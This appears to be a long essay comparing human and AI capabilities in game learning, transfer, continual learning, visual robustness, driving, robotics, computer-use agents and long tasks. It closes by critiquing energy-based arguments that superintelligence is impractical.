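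Priors can also mislead. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking the unfamiliar games for famous ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and then wasted actions testing rules from the wrong game. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, when the task was to find the right combination of keys. Early success could make the problem worse. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. It applied the same interpretation to the second level, where it didn't work, and got no further.

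Practice on similar puzzles is another kind of prior. A company could generate millions of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, whether companies intended it or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in the puzzles, although the prompt didn't specify which number meant which colour.

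The foundation made the private games different from the public ones to limit the benefit of such practice. If Astra's training nevertheless included many similar games, its low action counts partly reflect experience that the participants didn't have. The performance would be just as useful, but it would be weaker evidence that Astra can learn something entirely new as quickly.

People can also give a model a better method for playing the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the standard setup with the same parameters. Some of the gain came from replaying games with a score below 80 and keeping the better result.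 Even so, the number of tries Sol needed depended on its method as well as on what it had learned in training.

But a method that works on one game can fail on another. When the foundation tried a system of this sort from Duke University with Opus 4.6, the score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The official results therefore exclude systems that people built specially for the benchmark.

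### Using an old lesson in a new place

Besides using general knowledge of objects and space, people can notice that a new problem has the same hidden structure as an old one. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this too, using a puzzle with seven levers and a locked door. The player has 30 tries to find three ways of opening the door, and in each try can move two levers before pulling on the door. In one version, a single lever unlocks three others, any of which opens the door. In the other, any of three levers unlocks a fourth, which opens the door.

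Within a single puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Flash found all three solutions every time and needed 9.08 tries on average. The 80 people in a 2018 study needed 20.66 on average and succeeded 65% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also needed fewer tries than people, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed about as many.

The results were different when the players had already met a puzzle with the same structure. The levers were in new positions and could have new colours, so the old solutions did not work unchanged. People with this experience found their first solution in 4.99 tries on average, compared with 8.97 for people without it. None of the four models found its first solution significantly sooner, although each had received a written description of all three solutions to the earlier puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from the description only after it had solved the new puzzle once. Its second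 solution then took 1.13 more tries, compared with 3.30 without the description.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that people can apply an abstract structure to a new puzzle straight away, while models first have to connect it with the puzzle's details. They describe this as a difference in kind that more data or larger models won't remove.

The experiment is too limited to support such a strong conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash needed 4.75 tries to find its first solution without help, slightly fewer than people needed with help, so it had less room to improve. The models also read about the earlier puzzle, while people explored it themselves, and people may learn a structure better by discovering it. All four models are older than those that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in May.

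The later levels of each ARC-AGI-3 game build on rules from the earlier ones, so Astra's results suggest that newer models are better at carrying over what they have learned. But a new level usually looks much like the last, so the connection is easier to see than in the lever puzzle. The lever puzzle study is still the clearest sign here that people need fewer tries, and repeating it with Astra would show whether they still do.

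### Lessons that last

Astra's input holds what it works out during a game, but the next conversation starts without that information unless someone saves it. A person who learns a game on Monday will probably still know how to play it on Friday. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure this difference because each player encounters each game only once.

Saved notes can partly replace memory. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, reported in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that a small Gemini model scored 37% on the public games without notes. With notes that GPT-5.6 had written earlier, it scored 96% and used a third as many tokens. A company can give such notes to any number of models at once, which is much faster than teaching each one separately. But if the notes describe the same games, the improvement shows only that the model can follow good instructions, not that it has become better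 at learning new games.

Training lets a program retain what it learns without notes, but it used to take an enormous amount of experience. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program, DQN, to play Atari games using the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play for each game.

Later programs need much less practice. EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues described in 2024, plays each game for only two hours, about as long as the people it is compared with. It learns to predict the result of each action, uses these predictions to plan ahead, and reuses its stored experience many times. After those two hours, it beats the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. On those games, a program that starts with no knowledge of the world learns at least as efficiently as a person, even when it has to retain what it learns.

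EfficientZero V2 fails badly on some of the other games. In Private Eye, a detective game, it gets less than 1% of the human score. Points are rare in this game, so a program that learns from points gets little feedback for long stretches, whereas a person knows that a detective should look for clues. EfficientZero V2 also trains a separate network for each game, while a person learns all of them with the same brain.

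## Are people more reliable when conditions change?

EfficientZero V2 uses a separate network for each game, whereas a single network could lose an old game while learning a new one. People seem to keep their skills better than machines do, and those skills also seem to stay more reliable in bad light, on unfamiliar roads and over long working days. A human advantage of this kind can be in quality, if no AI system gets equally good results; in resources, if an AI system gets the same results but needs more data, time or money; or in breadth, if an AI system matches people only in a narrower range of conditions.

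### Learning without forgetting

Lasting learning means adding new skills and knowledge while keeping the old. Neural networks are bad at this. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

It happens because the same parameters hold both skills, and training adjusts them to fit the current examples without measuring the error on earlier ones. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind added a penalty for overwriting:

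L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of parameter i, and θ*_i is its value after the old task. F_i estimates how much the old task depends on parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps parameters that matter to the old task close to their old values and lets the others change more. But each further task restricts more parameters, so fewer are free to change when the network learns the next one.

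Developers can also mix old examples in with the new ones. This works well, but they have to keep the old data and process it again. Brains seem to need much less repetition. Olin-Ammentorp describes human learning as happening on several timescales at once: seconds for short-term memories, hours for integrating knowledge during sleep, and months for lasting skills.

Companies mostly avoid the problem by not changing a chatbot's parameters between releases. If every conversation changed them, each user would need a separate version of the model, and the operator would lose much of the saving from batching and have to repeat its safety tests after every change. So the model relies on saved notes and long inputs. Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) launched in August, accepts up to a million tokens. That is about 750,000 words, less than a child in a talkative home hears in a month. Software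 can store and search far more text than that in notes, but some skills are hard to write down.

Models trained with newer methods forget much less. In 2025, Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts and then tested it on unrelated questions. When they updated all the parameters, its score fell by 89%. When they updated only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, its score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as much. In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues described a method in which a model answers with a worked example in its input, then trains to give similar answers without the example. Since the training answers are close to what the model would have written anyway, its other abilities change less. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

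Both experiments covered far less than a person learns in a year. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) still counts lasting learning as a human advantage, although the review it cites for this dates from 2024. The advantage is mainly that people need fewer resources, because a company with enough examples can still teach its model the skill by retraining it on old and new data together. People also forget a great deal. Someone who hasn't thought about chemistry since school may remember almost none of it, whereas a model's parameters don't change when they go unused.

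### Seeing in poor conditions

A picture can be hard to recognise because it is blurred or noisy, shows an object from an odd angle, or contains changes meant to cause mistakes. People were once much better than neural networks at recognising such pictures. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that networks did much worse than people on pictures with added noise. Training a network on one kind of noise hardly helped it with another.

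A year later, Geirhos and colleagues found a likely reason. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. Adults go by shape about 96% of the time, compared with 20% to 40% for typical networks. Noise destroys fine texture but often leaves an object's outline visible. By 2021, however, the same group found that the best networks matched or beat people on most of the group's distorted pictures. Some of these networks had trained on hundreds of millions of images.

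Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed these data. A given amount of blur and a given amount of noise aren't equally hard to see through, so they put all the distortions on one scale, based on how much each one harmed human performance:

Δ = (l_d − l_u)/s_u

Here l_d and l_u are people's average accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures, after a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. s_u is the spread between people's scores on undistorted pictures. A Δ of −3 means that average accuracy, after the transformation, fell by three times that spread.

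On clear or barely distorted pictures, the models usually scored higher than people. Under heavy blur, people often scored higher. With two other distortions, which lowered the contrast or removed everything but fine detail, the ranking changed little as the pictures got harder. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than chance, so there was no human ability to compare with the models'. The remaining human lead is therefore limited to certain distortions, and these tests did not compare people with the largest models of late 2026.

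People and models also make different mistakes. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two viewers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Xu and colleagues found that people's errors resembled each other more than any model's errors resembled people's. Users therefore find a model's mistakes harder to predict than a person's, even when the model makes fewer.

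Recognizing objects from unusual angles used to be another weakness of neural networks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rotated 3D models of 51 kinds of object and had people and networks choose between two names for each picture. With unlimited viewing time, people chose correctly 98.9% of the time. The best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Ollikka and colleagues had picked about half of the rotated pictures because another network got them wrong, but the best network still scored only 82% on the rest.

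However, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, so one general-purpose model had almost closed this gap by 2024. People's accuracy on rotated objects also dropped to near the networks' level when they saw a picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. They seem to need a second or two to recognize an object at an unusual angle, so networks that answer in a single pass may stop too soon.

### How much seeing does it take?

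Young children can recognise objects in distorted or incomplete pictures after only a few years of seeing. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested 146 children for *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023). Those aged four to six already did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photos. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues found that children as young as three could identify incomplete or disrupted pictures flashed for a tenth of a second. The only models that did as well had trained on more examples of objects than a child could have seen.

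In ordinary recognition, people's main remaining advantage is that they need less data, and better training may reduce that advantage. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network on 1.5 million photos in a way that imitated how eyesight matures. They blurred and faded the photos at first to match a newborn's sight, then gradually made them clearer until they matched a 25-year-old's. One version of the network relied on shape 90% of the time, compared with 34% after ordinary training. A milder version relied on shape 70% of the time and was also slightly more accurate on normal photos.

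Both improved without any extra photos. The order of training also mattered, since shuffling the same blurred and faded stages produced a weaker preference for shape. The change in contrast had by far the largest effect, although earlier researchers had concentrated on blur. Networks trained this way were also more robust to distortions and to small, deliberately crafted changes to a picture.

People's lead in quality has lasted longest on those crafted changes. An attacker can calculate a change to each pixel that is too small to notice but makes a network mistake one object for another. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a network to resist such attacks on a standard set of tiny photos. It classified 74% of the altered pictures correctly, a record at the time. They estimated that people would get about 90% right rather than all of them, because some of the changes made the picture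 look like something else.

This comparison favors people more than it appears to, because the attacker uses the network's parameters to find its weak points, and nobody can do the same with a person's synapses. People might do worse on pictures designed for their particular brain.

Some basic visual puzzles also remained much easier for people than for AI models at the start of 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. Adults answered 94.1% correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 49.7% correctly, about 20 points behind six-year-olds in a smaller trial. It got only 13% on the tangled lines because it lost track of the line at crossings. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap on similar tasks. Children aged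 six and seven averaged 95.3 points and GPT-5 scored 67.3, and making models larger didn't reliably help.

Having to answer in words may have been part of the models' difficulty. People often trace a line with a finger or circle the odd one out, and Chen and colleagues found that image generators, which can draw on the picture, showed promise on some of the tasks hardest for language models. These scores are also almost a year old. Models have since improved a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, though its games test the ability to discover rules more than the ability to see.

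### Driving

A teenager learns to drive in roughly 20 to 50 hours. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. By 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven about 200 million miles on public roads, about 130,000 times as far. Waymo had also trained its software on billions of simulated miles. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software on and a person supervising.

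But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. At 15 waking hours a day, that is about 88,000 hours. Waymo's 200 million miles took about 6.7 million hours at the same speed, so if we count the teenager's whole waking life, the ratio falls from 130,000 to about 76. Most of those 88,000 hours had nothing to do with roads, so the fair ratio is probably between the two.

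The software also has to fit in the memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most 32 billion 4-bit parameters. A brain has at least 3,000 times as many synapses. According to the scaling laws for language models, a smaller network needs more data to reach the same performance, so a company that could put a much larger network in each car might need far fewer miles of driving data.

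These objections show that the raw mileage exaggerates the gap, but not that there is no gap. To show that, someone would have to give a general learning program the equivalent of a childhood's varied experience and then teach it to drive in 50 hours, which nobody has done.

Once trained, Waymo's cars are safer than people in the places where they operate. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo has an interest in these results, but it has little control over insurance claims, which come from the people involved in the crashes. Neither study covers enough driving to compare deaths, because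 American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

People can still drive in a wider range of conditions than self-driving cars can. A licensed driver can rent a car and drive in a country they have never visited, while Waymo prepares each service area in advance and has remote staff who advise cars in confusing situations. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many of them sent confirmation requests to the remote staff, creating a backlog. Cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service.

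A confused human driver blocks one junction, but an unfamiliar situation can stop hundreds of self-driving cars at once because the whole fleet runs the same software. The company can then correct the fault in every car with one update. People can still drive in a wider range of places, though this advantage has shrunk with each new city the cars serve. The cars are now safer than human drivers, at least for crashes that cause injuries.

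### Robots in factories and homes

Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A welding arm can repeat the same movement all day more precisely than any person could, as long as each part arrives in exactly the expected place. Humanoid robots have started to do slightly less predictable jobs. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant, though this was still one task at one workstation.

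Homes are much harder for robots because every kitchen has a different layout and people leave things in odd places. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Margondai and colleagues, reports that robots succeed at 12% of household tasks. Most adults could do nearly all of them, so people lead in quality as well as breadth, and this is probably their largest remaining lead. However, these tasks test control of a body as much as thinking, and a robot with a poor gripper can fail even when its software has chosen the right action.

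This gap seems to be shrinking too. In 2025, robots running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data, though not reliably. The company had trained the model on robot data from about 100 places, along with pictures and text from the web, and it did about as well in a new home as a model trained in that same home. More varied training can therefore replace some of the experience a robot would otherwise need in each new place.

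### Clicking and dragging

AI agents are slower than people even at using ordinary software, which changes less than a kitchen does. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 short tasks with 97 kinds of on-screen control, such as date pickers, menus and sliders. A person needed an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task.

The most successful agent, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 95.2% of the tasks. It completed only 56.1% in no more steps than the person took, and 85.3% in no more than twice as many. These figures overstate the agent's efficiency, because one of its steps could include up to four actions. The fastest combination of model and setup took 3.7 times as long as the person on tasks it completed, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long.

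The person had an advantage because they did every task twice and Guan and colleagues kept the shorter attempt. But two other people took only about 5% more steps per task, so this doesn't explain much of the gap. The tests may also understate what the agents can do, because Guan and colleagues didn't run the agents in the companies' own computer-use software.

The agents had the most trouble with movements that people find trivial. They correctly resized table columns 24% of the time and set a range on a slider 40% of the time, although a person needs at most two steps for either. An agent usually found the right slider but kept dragging it too far or not far enough. Guan and colleagues found no kind of control that was hard for people and easy for agents.

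Changes in the page's appearance also mattered. When a page had a moderate amount of clutter, agents that worked only from screenshots completed 14.3% fewer tasks, while those that also received a text description of the page's controls completed only 0.2% fewer. The screenshot-only agents therefore had trouble seeing the page rather than understanding the task. Developers can avoid much of this problem by giving agents a text version of the page or letting them control the software directly.

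On longer computer tasks, people no longer do better work than the best models. When OSWorld, a test that uses ordinary desktop programs, came out in 2024, people completed 72% of its tasks and the best model 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4. People's remaining lead is mostly in speed, though they are also better at dragging and other precise movements. On a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model that Guan and colleagues tested, completed 65% from screenshots alone and took 9.5 times as long as a person. It came out in February 2026, so newer models may have narrowed the gaps in both speed and precision.

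### Working for hours or days

An agent can be good at each step of a job and still fail to complete it. If it gets each step right 95.2% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 20-step job only 37% of the time.

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Most of the tasks are in software. This length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated it at about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model properly. If the trend continued, the figure would be about 39 hours by December. That fits how people use the best agents of late 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

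A success rate of 50% is too low for most jobs. Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

p = 0.5^(t/h)

and the longest task it can do with reliability p is

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

When h is 14.5 hours, an agent could do tasks of about 4.7 hours with 80% reliability, 2.2 hours with 90% and 13 minutes with 99%. Real agents may be somewhat less reliable, because the formula makes the 80% length about a third of the 50% length, while Margondai and colleagues put it nearer a quarter. But all these lengths are proportional to h, so if h doubles every seven months, they do too.

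People also fail at some long tasks, but in METR's data their success rate fell more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. Ord suggested that people may be better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. An older comparison, METR's 2024 tests on AI research problems, seemed to confirm this. The best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

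That result is now out of date. In the TasteVal experiments of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best expert on projects allowed up to 40 hours of computing time. The experiments tested only how well people and models plan and interpret research, but they remove the best evidence that a project's length alone gives people an advantage.

Whether people are still more reliable over long work now depends largely on how easily someone can check the result. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

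1 − 0.5^n

which comes to 97% for five attempts. When an automatic test can identify the good one, the operator can discard the rest, and the human lead becomes one of resources, if there is any lead at all. In practice the attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is smaller. Repeating the work also doesn't help when mistakes have immediate consequences, as they do when an agent sends a payment, or when checking a report takes an expert as long as writing it.

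## Does the brain's energy advantage make superintelligence impractical?

On some tasks, such as learning an unfamiliar game, a brain still uses far less energy than an AI system. A few researchers go further and argue that the brain's low power puts superintelligence out of reach, because a machine that surpassed people would need more electricity than any country can supply. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimated its power demand with a single formula:

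E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one brain, which Stiefel and Coggan put at 12 watts rather than the usual 20. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people the machine has to outdo, and s is the margin required. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people often imagine that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to the great apes.

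With f at 2.7 × 10^13 and all 8 billion people as the rival, the formula gives

12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

which is about 2% of the Sun's total output. If the machine has to beat only one person, the answer is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times what all the power stations in the United States could generate in 2022. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely with present computer designs, though they think hardware that works more like a brain might make it possible.

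### Where the factor f comes from

Almost all of this number comes from f. Stiefel and Coggan took it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so they multiplied the power by 10,000 and got 2.7 gigawatts. They divided this by the brain's 12 watts, then multiplied the result by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than real tissue.

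Stiefel and Coggan divide 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and get 9 × 10^8, but the correct result is 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of that. After the correction for time, f should be about 6.8 × 10^12. The machine that beats one person would still need 200 times the generating capacity of the United States, so the slip hardly affects their conclusion.

The choice of a simulation affects the estimate far more. Simulating one second of activity in the 10 million neurons took eight hours at about 1,460 trillion FLOPs per second. That is about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 4 × 10^23 for one second of a whole human brain. Using Stiefel and Coggan's f therefore assumes about 400 million times as much computation as the 10^15 FLOPs per second that Carlsmith considers probably enough.

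Stiefel and Coggan compare the brain and the computer to an ox and a car, which have to do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. But an engineer would find out how much fuel the car needs by measuring how much it uses while pulling the cart. Stiefel and Coggan's f is closer to the fuel needed to run a detailed simulation of the ox.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan expected this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but say it would still have to do the same amount of computation. They argue that the simple units of an artificial network can't replace a neuron, because a single neuron processes information in so many ways, including through chemical and genetic changes inside the cell. They reject clever programs as a shortcut because they consider them neither flexible nor adaptable, and they discount success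 in limited areas such as writing text.

They also think their f is too low. The simulation left out much of what neurons do, including some of the changes in synapses that underlie learning, and part of the brain's 12 watts goes on upkeep rather than computation.

They accept that a machine that skipped the precise biological detail might use 1,000 times less energy, but say this wouldn't solve the problem. For a machine that rivals a single human, it nearly does. The estimate falls from 970 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts) to 0.97, which is less than the 1.2 terawatts that American power stations can generate. Correcting the arithmetic as well brings it down to 0.24 terawatts. That is still an absurd amount of power for one machine, but it contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions put the demand orders of magnitude above what a large industrial nation uses.

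The paper offers no measurement to support the premise that equal intelligence needs equal computation, and the AI systems of 2026 are strong evidence against it. If f were 2.7 × 10^13 for professional work, a machine would need 324 terawatt-hours to match an hour of an expert's thinking, which takes 12 watt-hours in a 12-watt brain. The United States generates roughly that much electricity in a month. But the agents that Zeinali and colleagues measured needed 26 to 73 watt-hours for each hour of expert time they saved.

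The agents were general-purpose models working on assignments from 44 occupations, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of dozens of games without instructions. Stiefel and Coggan said clever programs lack this kind of adaptability. They could reply that these are still limited tasks. Nobody has built a machine that does everything a person does, and robots fail at most household chores. But if they dismiss each such success as too narrow, no evidence could count against their premise until a machine can do everything.

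Steven Byrnes, who won one of the prizes for checking Cannell's work, also rejects the idea that human-level AI would need impossible amounts of electricity. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he calls the idea obviously untrue if his estimate of the required hardware is even remotely right.

In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that imitating a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces. They give no new value for f, although the Blue Brain Project has since closed. They also say that nobody may know exactly how efficient the brain is until neuroscientists find a biological equivalent of the FLOP. This makes it hard to be confident in any value of f based on simulations.

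Chiel and colleagues also argue that on processors such as GPUs, energy use grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons, while in brains it grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. This is true of networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, and it would make very large machines disproportionately expensive to run. Developers already avoid some of this energy use by using only some of a model's parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The paper is mainly a case for research into brain-inspired hardware, which would be worth having even if superintelligence doesn't depend on it.

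### The formula with measured values

The formula is more useful if f comes from tasks that AI systems do. For text at talking speed, f is about 0.1. For expert work it is between 1 and 4, and for Astra's games it is probably at least several hundred and can't be more than about a million. These values assume a 20-watt brain, but using 12 watts would raise them by less than a factor of two. The table uses Stiefel and Coggan's 12 watts and their threefold margin. The middle column uses the world's roughly 9 million researchers as the group to outdo.

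| Energy use relative to a brain (f) | One person | 9 million researchers | All 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 W | 324 MW | 288 GW |
| 100 | 3.6 kW | 32 GW | 29 TW |
| 1,000,000 | 36 MW | 324 TW | 288,000 TW |
| 2.7 × 10^13 (Stiefel and Coggan) | 970 TW | 8.7 × 10^9 TW | 7.8 × 10^12 TW |

The number of people matters as much as f. Stiefel and Coggan include all of humanity because people solve problems in groups, though they acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one. At any moment, billions of people are asleep or busy with something unrelated to the problem, and no number of average people can replace an expert surgeon. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to do better than people in virtually every domain, but it could work on one problem after another instead of doing everyone's thinking at once.

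At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, 3.6 kilowatts costs about $3,200 a year, which many companies could afford, and 36 megawatts costs about $32 million, which a large company could easily afford. These figures rest on two guesses, however. One is that three times the energy would give a large enough margin of superiority, which nobody knows. The other is the value of f, which can only be measured on tasks that AI systems can already do and might be much higher for tasks that no machine can do yet.

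### How much power AI has in 2026

AI companies already have far more than 36 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November was a site in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic share, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could power about 288,000 systems that each outdo one person if each system drew 3.6 kilowatts, or 28 if each drew 36 megawatts.

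AI data centres totalled about 29.6 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to a Stanford estimate reported in AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. This is close to the 32 gigawatts that the formula gives for outdoing the world's researchers when f is 100. Outdoing everybody would take 288 gigawatts when f is 1, about ten times the data centres' total, and 29 terawatts when f is 100, about a thousand times the total. The world generates only about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so a machine that had to replace humanity's combined thinking would need to be nearly as efficient as a brain.

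Power already limits where companies can build data centers. Thirty gigawatts is about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, so Epoch AI expects the United States and China to meet the demand more easily. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would reach about 4 gigawatts by mid-2028, but the largest site Epoch AI currently expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have 2.3.

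Stiefel and Coggan's second reason for doubt was that few people were trying to build such systems. In 2023 they described research on general intelligence as a niche, and thought superintelligence would take a concentrated effort like those that produced nuclear weapons and particle colliders. Lack of effort is no longer a plausible obstacle. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, and Quartz (2026) cites projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Much of that goes into AI, though some pays for ordinary cloud services.

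### Dettmers on the limits of chips

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) makes a stronger case because it starts from the chips that AI companies use. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is best known for methods of running and training large models with low-precision numbers. His essay argues against both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, which he takes to include physical work.

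Dettmers starts with the movement of data. To compute anything useful, a processor has to bring distant pieces of information together and combine them. Smaller transistors make combining them more efficient, but Dettmers says the resources needed to move them rise with the square of the distance. A chip's large on-board memories are slower than its small ones, even though they use the same technology, because the data has further to travel. NVIDIA could fit many more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but it couldn't supply them with data fast enough to keep them busy.

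Dettmers then argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI developers could afford this while GPUs were also improving exponentially. Suppose each gain in ability takes four times as much computation as the last, while a dollar buys twice as much computation each time. Spending then doubles with each gain and is 32 times as high after five gains. If chips stop improving, spending quadruples with each gain and is 1,024 times as high after five.

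He thinks chips have stopped improving in this sense. In his view, GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018, and since then manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects the gains from connecting GPUs more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027. That would leave, in his words, "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

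Dettmers is partly right about the hardware. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per joule, and a Rubin GPU performs about 2.2 trillion, only 60% more after four years. Most of Rubin's much larger headline gain therefore comes from using numbers with fewer bits. However, the energy efficiency of moving data has improved faster than that of 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin reads its memory about six times as fast as the H100 for about two and a half times the power.

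Broader figures also show continuing gains. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI found, while the record for power has doubled every ten. The largest sites have therefore been getting more computation from each watt:

2^(12/7) / 2^(12/10) = 3.3/2.3 ≈ 1.4 times as much each year

OpenAI's growth also implies that hardware was still becoming more energy-efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. Neither comparison refutes Dettmers's forecast, because his claim is about performance per dollar, and part of the gains may come from lower precision, a source of improvement he expects to run out.

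### Unused capacity and a year of results

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the computing company Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Perfect software could therefore make training five times as fast on the same hardware.

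No software will get that far, because the circuits are often idle while they wait for data, the problem Dettmers describes. But good software can shorten the wait by using each piece of data several times while it is close to the circuits. Fu also pointed out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so they weren't evidence of what the newest clusters would achieve. Together AI sells computing power and has a financial interest in this view.

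The two debated in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu said AI agents could already help write low-level GPU software, which he considered one of the hardest kinds of programming. Dettmers also urged people to use agents. He had argued in his essay that even a superintelligence could do little to improve the software that runs AI models. But if agents can help write that software, they can help recover some of the unused capacity.

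Dettmers's own research is another example of progress without better chips. In a January post on building coding agents, he describes getting a small model with 8 billion parameters to fix real software bugs. At first, the model solved almost none of the problems in a standard test. It often miscopied function names, so he added a program that matched each wrong name to the closest real one, and the score rose to 7%. Making sure the model's commands always ended properly raised the score to 14%, and further similar corrections raised it to 24%.

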